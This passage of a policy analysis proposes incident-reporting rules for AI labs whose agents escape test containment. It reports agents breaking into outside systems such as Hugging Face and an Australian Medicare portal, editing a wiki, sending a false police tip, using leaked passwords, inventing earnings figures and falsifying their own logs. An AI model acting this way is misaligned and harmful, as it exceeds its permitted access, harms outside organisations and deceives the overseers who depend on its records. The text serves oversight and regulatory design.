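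Companies can easily supply the missing figure. NHTSA made Cruise report every 90 days how many miles its cars had driven in each postal area and whether a person was on board as a backup. The closest equivalent for AI labs is the count of test runs that Anthropic published in July.

### Nuclear power's confidential ratings

In nuclear power, by contrast, an insurer can reportedly see safety ratings that the public cannot. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants but does not publish the grades. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the operators own, reportedly considers the grades when it sets premiums. If so, an operator with poor grades pays more for insurance.

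This would give an insurer much of what it lacks when it deals with AI labs. But the confidential grades supplement a compulsory system, in which operators must report significant events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which publishes many of the reports. Power companies in different regions also seldom compete for the same customers, whereas the leading AI labs do, so a lab would have more to lose by opening its records to a body that its rivals helped to run.

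### Features that would transfer

Wei and Heim compared reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The table combines some of their findings with the cases above. The last column is a judgement about AI labs, not a finding from those industries.

| Feature | Experience elsewhere | Fit with AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must report serious events to a regulator | Manufacturers filed an estimated 90% of reports in a central US database of drug and device problems, because they had to | Good: the labs are few and easy to identify |
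| A trigger that needs little judgement | Under vague rules, car makers denied that defects existed or concerned safety | Good for entry into an outside system, harder for deception |
| A brief first report, with details later | Wei and Heim consider this suitable for severe AI incidents | Good: investigations take weeks |
| Several routes for reports | Doctors, laboratories and poison control centres all report pesticide injuries | Partial: outsiders often cannot tell whose agent it was |
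| Confidential near-miss reports to a body that cannot punish | Succeeded in aviation and attracted few companies in rail | Uncertain: rivalry is strong and unions are almost absent |

The car makers' evasions show why a reporting trigger should depend on facts an outsider could check. One manufacturer denied that a problem affected safety and later recalled its cars because of it.

The experience of the nine industries also suggests that a harm threshold can miss most incidents. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, and 82% caused none. If containment failures follow a similar pattern, a law that requires reports only after death or injury will collect almost none. Most industries use compulsory reports for severe harm and voluntary ones for near misses. This works because severe harm is common enough in hospitals and on the roads to produce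 a steady supply of compulsory reports, whereas no known AI containment failure in 2026 injured anyone.

Some reports may be better sent to a body other than the regulator. Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. For instance, an agency that had approved a lab's safety plan might not want to hear that the plan had failed. Aviation reduces this problem by assigning regulation, investigation and the collection of confidential reports to three separate bodies.

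### Where the comparison is weak

There are far fewer frontier labs than airlines, hospitals or companies that hold personal data. In March 1996, ASRS received 2,568 reports, 1,815 of them from airline pilots, so one pilot's report did not stand out the way one lab's would. Having so few labs also makes it hard to measure a law's effect. Romanosky and colleagues could compare 50 states that adopted data breach laws at different times, but the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois cover much the same few companies. If one of these laws makes a lab more careful, the lab will probably be more careful everywhere, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

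Containment failures also leave no wreckage to alert outsiders. A crashed airliner attracts rescuers and reporters within hours, and the San Francisco crash led to an injured woman, police involvement and a video. Cruise could leave the dragging out of its report, but it couldn't hide the crash. The best evidence of a containment failure is often in the lab's own logs, so the penalties Cruise faced would deter a lab much less unless an inspector could also see those logs.

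Victims of identity theft eventually find a debt they did not run up. In one survey that Romanosky and colleagues cite, 56% did not know how the thief had got their details. They could still complain, and researchers used the complaints to measure identity theft without relying on the companies. Organisations whose systems an AI agent has entered may never notice, as harmoniousdiscourse stresses, and so may never complain.

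Breach laws have never fully solved the problem of slow discovery, even though breaches have identifiable victims. Bisogni and colleagues examined notices from 2014 and found that companies notified people an average of 44 days after discovering a breach, but 102 days after the breach itself. More than half of the delay therefore came before the legal duty to notify had begun.

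## Proposed reporting rules for frontier AI and the objections to them

Some proposed rules for frontier AI would address the slow discovery of containment failures, a problem that data breach laws largely did not address for breaches. Others would widen the range of events labs must report, make labs more likely to report what they find, or help others learn from the reports. These changes depend on one another, because a lab with excellent logs can stay silent if the law doesn't cover the event, and a broad reporting duty with heavy fines achieves little if nobody reads the logs.

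### Which events a lab would have to report

In September, GovAI recommended that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Covering training and evaluation would matter most in Europe, where the AI Act's exclusion for research and testing may exempt most known containment failures. California's rules already cover developers from the start of training, but their reporting trigger leaves out most of what goes wrong in tests.

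Earlier proposals were narrower. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) compared frontier AI with aviation and civil nuclear power and called for compulsory reporting, but only of incidents after deployment. Such a law might not have covered the unreleased models that took part in the 2026 break-ins.

Arnold and Llerena argue that deception or loss of control should be enough to require a report, but that neither should be necessary. They would base reporting on what information is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Good candidates for reporting are events that nobody expected, that show advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or that reveal a failure of safety or security. This is a sensible principle for people writing a law, but an engineer would struggle to apply it. A lab could avoid reporting an "unexpected"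 event by saying it had expected it. Arnold and Llerena therefore want an agency to have a narrow power to write and revise the detailed rules.

### A sample trigger

An engineer should be able to tell from the logs whether a trigger applies. A draft might read:

> A developer must notify the regulator within 72 hours of receiving credible information that an AI system it was training, testing or using internally:
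>
> (a) entered, changed or disrupted an outside party's computer system or account without that party's permission;
>
> (b) tried to do so and failed; or
>
> (c) connected to an outside network from an environment that should have had no such connection.
>
> The duty applies whoever or whatever caused the failure, whether or not it did any harm, and whether or not the model is on sale. The developer must count other breaches of its written limits and report the totals every three months.

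The table applies the draft to three cases from 2026 and one invented one.

| Case | Clause | First notice due |
|---|---|---|
| Real intrusion: OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | (c) from about 26 May; (a) from 20 July | About 29 May |
| Misconfigured test: Anthropic's three cases | (a) and (c) | 27 July |
| Blocked attempt: malicious code that a maintainer rejected during the UK government's test | (b) | 31 July, if the duty covers outside testers |
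| Trivial violation: an agent saves a file in the wrong folder on its own test machine | None | Counted in the quarterly total |

Clause (c) makes the biggest difference. An OpenAI team saw agents on the internet in late May, so a regulator would have heard about them some six weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face began. The regulator might have done nothing with such a short notice. But someone at OpenAI would have had to record in May that agents were on the internet, which the people leading the response in July did not know.

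The draft requires only the developer to report. In the UK case, the government's AI Security Institute ran the test, and the developers could not report an attempt until the institute told them about it. A better draft would also require whoever runs the test to report.

The words "without that party's permission" cause another problem, because anyone may edit the German wiki or send a tip to the Philadelphia police, and a lab could argue that its agents had permission to do both. Legislators could add a clause for agents that act on outside parties beyond the limits of their task. That would cover the wiki edits and the false tip, but also an agent that opens the wrong web page, so the clause would need an exception for merely reading public material.

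### Trivial reports and small developers

The evidence on actual intrusions suggests that broad triggers would not bring regulators the flood of trivial reports that critics fear. Anthropic's first search of 141,006 test runs would have produced three notices, one for each organisation its models entered. Some researchers at the labs guess that hundreds or thousands of escapes happened in the summer of 2026. Even 2,500 reports would be slightly fewer than NASA's aviation reporting system received in March 1996 alone.

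The number of failed attempts is harder to predict, because an agent can try thousands of passwords in a few minutes, so the rule should let a lab report attempts with the same cause in one notice. Arnold and Llerena would ask for little detail about a wide range of events and require more demanding disclosures only for a few serious ones. They also expect regulators to stop requiring reports on some types of event once regulators understand those types well. Regulators would still need staff who can read the reports.

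Another objection is that small developers can't afford to comply. This is not yet a serious problem under California's law. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, counted only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, xAI and OpenAI. That count may be too low, because labs seldom publish how much computing power they use in training, so outsiders can't always tell which companies the law covers.

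The burden could become a real problem if legislators replaced the computing threshold. Matias and Zhang argue that such thresholds can't account for the risks of agents. They would instead look at a system's autonomy, its tools and where people use it. A start-up whose agent books flights might then have to report. Matias and Zhang also recommend infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, which would help small companies most.

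### Making labs look for failures

A duty to report known failures can discourage a lab from looking for them. Arnold and Llerena answer that reporting duties need minimum requirements for the underlying assessments, so that a lab can't avoid reporting by assessing less. None of the seven headline recommendations in GovAI's brief is a duty for labs to look for failures.

Such a duty could begin with a simple check after each test. Software would compare the outgoing connections with a list of permitted ones, and a person would examine any mismatches. Labs would also have to search again when another lab disclosed a new kind of failure. The work seems manageable, since Anthropic found its first six problem runs within a day of starting its review.

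Anthropic's first search also missed a break-in, so a regulator would need to know how well a lab searches. An auditor could measure this by planting records of fake break-ins in a copy of the logs. A lab that found 45 out of 50 would have a detection rate of about 90% for failures of that kind. Real failures may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the test would work best if the auditor modelled the fakes on cases that other labs had missed.

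A lab could file a signed report every three months, even if it had found no containment failures. The report would include the number of test runs, the number the lab had searched for failures and the number of failures it had found. Regulators could punish the lab for a false report, but they would have no statement to disprove if it filed nothing. Insurers could also learn more from a report of no failures in 100,000 searched runs than from no report.

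### Keeping logs and tracing agents

GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. Known cases suggest how long they should keep it. Anthropic found a January break-in in August, and Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the earliest episode OpenAI published that September had happened the previous October. A lab that deleted its logs after 90 days could have lost the evidence in both cases, so two years would be a safer minimum.

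The records also have to be reliable. Matias and Zhang warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no dependable way to prevent this. Labs should keep network logs on a system that the agents under test can't reach, because agents may falsify their own records, as some did at OpenAI.

GovAI also recommends more reliable ways to trace agents to their developers. An agent's outgoing traffic could carry a digital signature that identifies the lab. This would work for an agent that accidentally reaches the internet through a badly configured test, but an agent trying to hide might remove the signature or work through someone else's server.

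A confidential lookup service could help a victim link an intrusion to a lab's test without the agent's cooperation. Labs would record the network addresses their tests used, and a victim could send an agency the address and time of an intrusion to check against those records. Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence and could have checked it before OpenAI made contact. The service would have helped RubyGems only if the agents' traffic led back to an address that OpenAI had recorded. The agency should keep the addresses secret, because an attacker could otherwise try to disguise an intrusion as a lab's test.

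No lookup service would identify every agent, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. Matias and Zhang point out that the developers of such models often can't observe incidents. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. They conclude that reporting should cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that build and run agents.

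Although this is a good reason not to rely entirely on reports from frontier labs, it does little to justify exempting them from reporting. A lab that plans to release an open model still tests it first and can see what happens. After release, the same duty could apply to a company that runs the model as part of its business, though it would be nearly useless against somebody who deliberately releases a worm.

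### Penalties and safe harbours

Even a lab that finds a failure may decide that reporting it costs too much. Suppose that reporting a break-in would cost a lab $5 million in lawsuits and lost contracts. If the lab hides it, there is a one-in-five chance that the break-in comes out anyway and the lab pays the same $5 million plus a $1 million fine. Hiding it then costs $1.2 million on average, so a lab that cares only about money will hide it.

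A legislature could change that decision by raising the fine above $20 million. A $1 million fine would also be enough if a safe harbour brought the cost of reporting below $1.2 million, or if the legislature raised the chance of exposure above five in six. The figures are invented, but they show why a fine the size of California's must be combined with other rules.

GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also describes a kind of bond that developers would pay in advance and get back gradually as long as they took part in good faith. For example, a lab might deposit $50 million and recover $10 million a year. The bond would make concealment costly even if no court fined the lab, but somebody would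 still have to check whether the lab had reported everything it knew.

Hoefer raises the objection that a candid report can incriminate the lab. A safe harbour could address this by barring courts and regulators from using the report itself against the lab, while leaving them free to prove the same facts with other evidence. A hotel chain, for example, could still use its own logs to sue over a break-in.

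Full immunity would go too far, because victims could not recover their losses from a lab that reported. A fairer rule would reduce regulatory fines but leave victims' claims intact. It would protect only a lab that reported on time and told the affected party, and would exclude anyone who had knowingly let the intrusion continue. Lawyers might still advise a lab to say as little as possible, since labs often fear the victim's lawsuit most.

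### What whistleblowers can report

Whistleblowers can make hidden failures more likely to come out. According to LawAI, California's SB 53 helps them more than earlier state law did. Any employee can report a suspected violation of the law to the authorities, including a lab's failure to report a critical safety incident. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the violation occurred, so someone who is honestly mistaken is still protected.

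That protection depends on the law's narrow definition of an incident. Staff who had revealed OpenAI's use of the German wiki, for instance, would have had trouble arguing that the company had broken a duty to report it. A broader definition would therefore also protect more whistleblowers, without any change to the whistleblower provisions.

SB 53 also lets some employees report dangers that involve no violation, but only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents and the danger comes from what the law defines as a catastrophic risk. LawAI finds it unclear how many people the job requirement covers. An engineer worried about an agent's access to a company's payroll could seldom meet the catastrophic risk requirement. LawAI calls its threshold of more than 50 deaths unprecedented and notes that New York's general whistleblower law covers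 significant harm to even one person.

Contractors and outside evaluators are not protected, which is a serious omission because a contractor that runs a test may be the first to notice a failure. Irregular's staff could have been the only people who knew about the connection error in Anthropic's tests. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* tells members of its extended workforce to take a concern to their own employer first, unless it involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. This rule is ordinary in business, but a contractor that made a mistake may not want to tell its client.

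California's maximum fine for retaliation, $10,000 per violation, is also small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. An employee can sue for damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation, and LawAI suggests that such a suit could be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

SB 53 requires large developers to run an internal channel where employees can raise concerns anonymously, and to update the employee monthly and the board quarterly. These updates make it harder for directors to claim later that they did not know about a problem. But LawAI warns that the emergency office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act where no law was broken.

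### Outside assessors with inside access

Labs have started to give outsiders access usually reserved for employees. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff now had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

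OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November. OpenAI made agreements with METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

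These arrangements could help with both detection and disclosure, because an assessor may find a failure the lab missed or report one it would rather keep quiet. But an assessor who can't choose which period or system to examine may do excellent work and still miss the worst incident. The August investigation at OpenAI excluded May and most of June, when agents were using the German wiki.

Delaying a report can do more harm than redacting it. Redacting the details of a software flaw may protect other companies without hiding that a break-in happened. But if a lab can postpone the whole report by three months, an insurer may renew the lab's policy before learning about the break-in. Legislators could allow short delays if the assessor tells a regulator immediately, and could require every published report to state where the lab removed material.

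Anthropic compares METR staff to examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't choose which agency examines it or end the arrangement when it dislikes the findings. Private assessors have fewer legal powers and need to stay on good terms with the lab. Matias and Zhang call for strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest in reporting. Such standards should cover free access to models as well as money. METR accepted free access for its August investigation.

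### The case for voluntary reporting

Companies can start reporting voluntarily long before a legislature agrees on what counts as a reportable incident. OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode on 5 September and published its reporting framework 11 days later. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the episode did not fit cleanly into either the security-breach or the serious-harm category in the EU's code of practice. A company can cover such a case in its own framework before officials revise the code.

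OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports on six episodes. Constantin (2026) writes in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that all six involved unreleased research models or training runs. In one, a model searched public code for leaked passwords to online services, used one it found, and invented earnings figures when it still couldn't find the real ones. None of the published descriptions mentions a death or injury, so state law probably would not have required OpenAI to report any of the episodes.

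Under the framework, any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI promises to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer, though the company may publish an initial notice first. Employees overruled by colleagues can appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI also says it favours disclosure when the significance of an event is uncertain, whereas a narrow legal trigger encourages companies not to disclose such events.

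Labs may also speak more frankly when they aren't reporting to a prosecutor. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that models had advanced faster than the company expected, but that there were also things it could improve internally. A lawyer preparing a compulsory report might have removed the admission that the company could improve.

The framework is weakest on the failures that matter most to outsiders. Complex cases involving third parties will generally go on the slowest track, which has no fixed deadline in the published account. A break-in at a hospital could therefore take longer to disclose than a model's false citation. Security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details further. Some delay is reasonable while a victim repairs its systems, but a law could require a confidential notice in the meantime.

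OpenAI also decides which cases qualify, and appeals go to its own executives. Its rivals don't have to follow the framework, so OpenAI may look more dangerous than they do just because it publishes. A legal duty binding its rivals too would protect it from this disadvantage. Chen said the company hoped to inform "shared standards and regulations", and OpenAI argued in its post that decisions about AI should draw on evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves". The framework is therefore a better argument for a common rule than against one.

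### Investigations, repairs and shared lessons

Incident reports improve safety only if someone acts on them. GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, followed by a plan to fix the failure and checks that the developer has carried it out. It also wants regulators to make sure the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

In the August investigation at OpenAI, the outsiders disagreed with the company about why its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which shows what independence can add. Repairs also need checking, since OpenAI's agents were back on the internet a day after it restarted its tests in July. A rule could forbid a lab from restarting a failed test until someone outside the team has confirmed the repair. This would slow research, so the rule should apply only to tests in which an agent escaped containment.

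Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already have an agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The threat category covers unauthorised access to a model, but not a model's unauthorised access to someone else's systems. A containment failure might still qualify as a vulnerability or a capability of concern. However, the institute found it unclear how the companies had put the agreement into practice, and the four named companies do not include smaller developers or test contractors.

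Governments could also share more information with each other. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU's AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements. They also suggest that American officials draw on the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute. Within the United States, they criticise state limits on sharing assessments of internal use, because the federal government is usually better equipped to handle national security threats.

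Labs object that wider sharing could leak trade secrets or teach attackers how to break out of a sandbox. The risk is real, but most recipients of a report don't need the details that create it. Rival labs need to know which control failed and how to check for the same fault. A regulator may need the full logs. Customers and insurers would usually need only the date, the type of failure, its rough severity and how the lab found it.

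An insurer could get this information even if the regulator did not publish individual reports. The regulator could give each lab a certified statement of its reporting record, including the number of runs the lab had searched and the results of any audit. A lab with a good record would want to show the statement to its insurer, and the insurer could ask why another lab refused. This would bring the market closer to one in which sellers of good products disclose their quality. It would work only if the regulator checked the record, because otherwise a lab could get a statement showing no failures without having searched its logs.

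### Australia after the Medicare breach

Australia has proposed some of the broadest new duties. An OpenAI agent entered the Medicare statistics portal and three other systems in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in mid-September, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government commissioned a rapid review that month and announced on 10 November that it accepted all 18 recommendations.

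Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the direct effects as minor and said there was no indication that the agent had obtained personal details, so the incident might have fallen below a reporting threshold based on harm. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department, found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate but called its later engagement constructive. It also found that the government's procedures suited malicious cyberattacks and that officials were slow to consider the wider implications of a non-malicious intrusion by an AI agent.

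The Australian government plans a new AI safety regulator and a bill in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that fail to notify the government quickly or refuse independent checks of their models. The Australian AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that the security duties would apply during development as well as deployment, so the law could cover tests like the one behind the breach.

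The recommendations are more cautious than the announcement. The review recommends that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of events including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, so accepting the recommendation does not commit the government to a particular trigger or deadline. But the Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the new rules will require companies to report breaches, and Albanese's public promises would make it awkward to leave that requirement out of the bill.

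Two other recommendations could work against each other. One would protect companies that disclose incidents and near misses, much as Australia's Limited Use rules do. Those rules restrict how the government can use information that a company volunteers about a cyber incident, but they do not rule out criminal enforcement. The other would make it a criminal offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm that its model then causes. If Australia copied the existing protection and added the offence, a lab might worry that reporting an incident in confidence would help build a criminal case against it.

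Supporters of the offence think fines are too weak. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Guardian that AI companies are so wealthy that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough", and he wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. The bill could impose criminal liability and still encourage reporting by treating a prompt report as evidence of reasonable steps and reserving prosecution for companies that ignored known dangers or concealed them.

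### What each regime would change

The table compares the main existing and proposed regimes. "Insurers" means an insurer that has no contractual right to a lab's records.

| Regime | Range of events | Detection | Disclosure | Learning | Would insurers see the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force | Mostly injury or catastrophe, plus some deception | No duty to search | Deadlines, fines and some whistleblower protection | Annual totals from 2027 | Totals only |
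| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | Same definition | Outside audits in Illinois | 72-hour deadline | Short reports to state agencies | Probably not |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Four serious harms; the Code adds serious cyber breaches | Duty to track incidents; regulator can ask questions | Large fines | Causes and fixes go to the AI Office | No |
| US federal guidance, voluntary | Control incidents and near misses | Better logs and monitoring | Reporting channels without penalties | Root-cause analysis shared with agencies | Not directly |
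| OpenAI's framework, voluntary | Misaligned behaviour, including in training | Staff can flag cases | Public deadlines for simpler cases | Published reports | Yes, for cases OpenAI publishes |
| Embedded assessors, voluntary | Agreed scope | Outsiders can examine internal evidence | Independent reports, subject to redaction and, at OpenAI, requests for delay | Published findings | Partly |
| GovAI's proposals | Near misses, training, evaluation and internal use | Data preservation and tracing | Trial safe harbours | Independent investigations, checked repairs and shared lessons | Only if regulators publish or share results |
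| Arnold and Llerena's proposals | Triggers without harm; more coverage of unreleased models | Minimum standards for assessments | Confidentiality and pooled reports | Sharing between governments and, where suitable, with the public | Partly, but pooled reports would not identify labs |
| Australia's plans | Potentially broad, including near misses | Independent model checks | Penalties and possible protection for disclosures | Closer exchange with labs | Undecided |
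| CSIS database, proposed | Routine incidents voluntarily; severe ones in some sectors by law | No duty to search | Anonymity and legal protection | Shared incident data | Yes, but usually without the lab's name |
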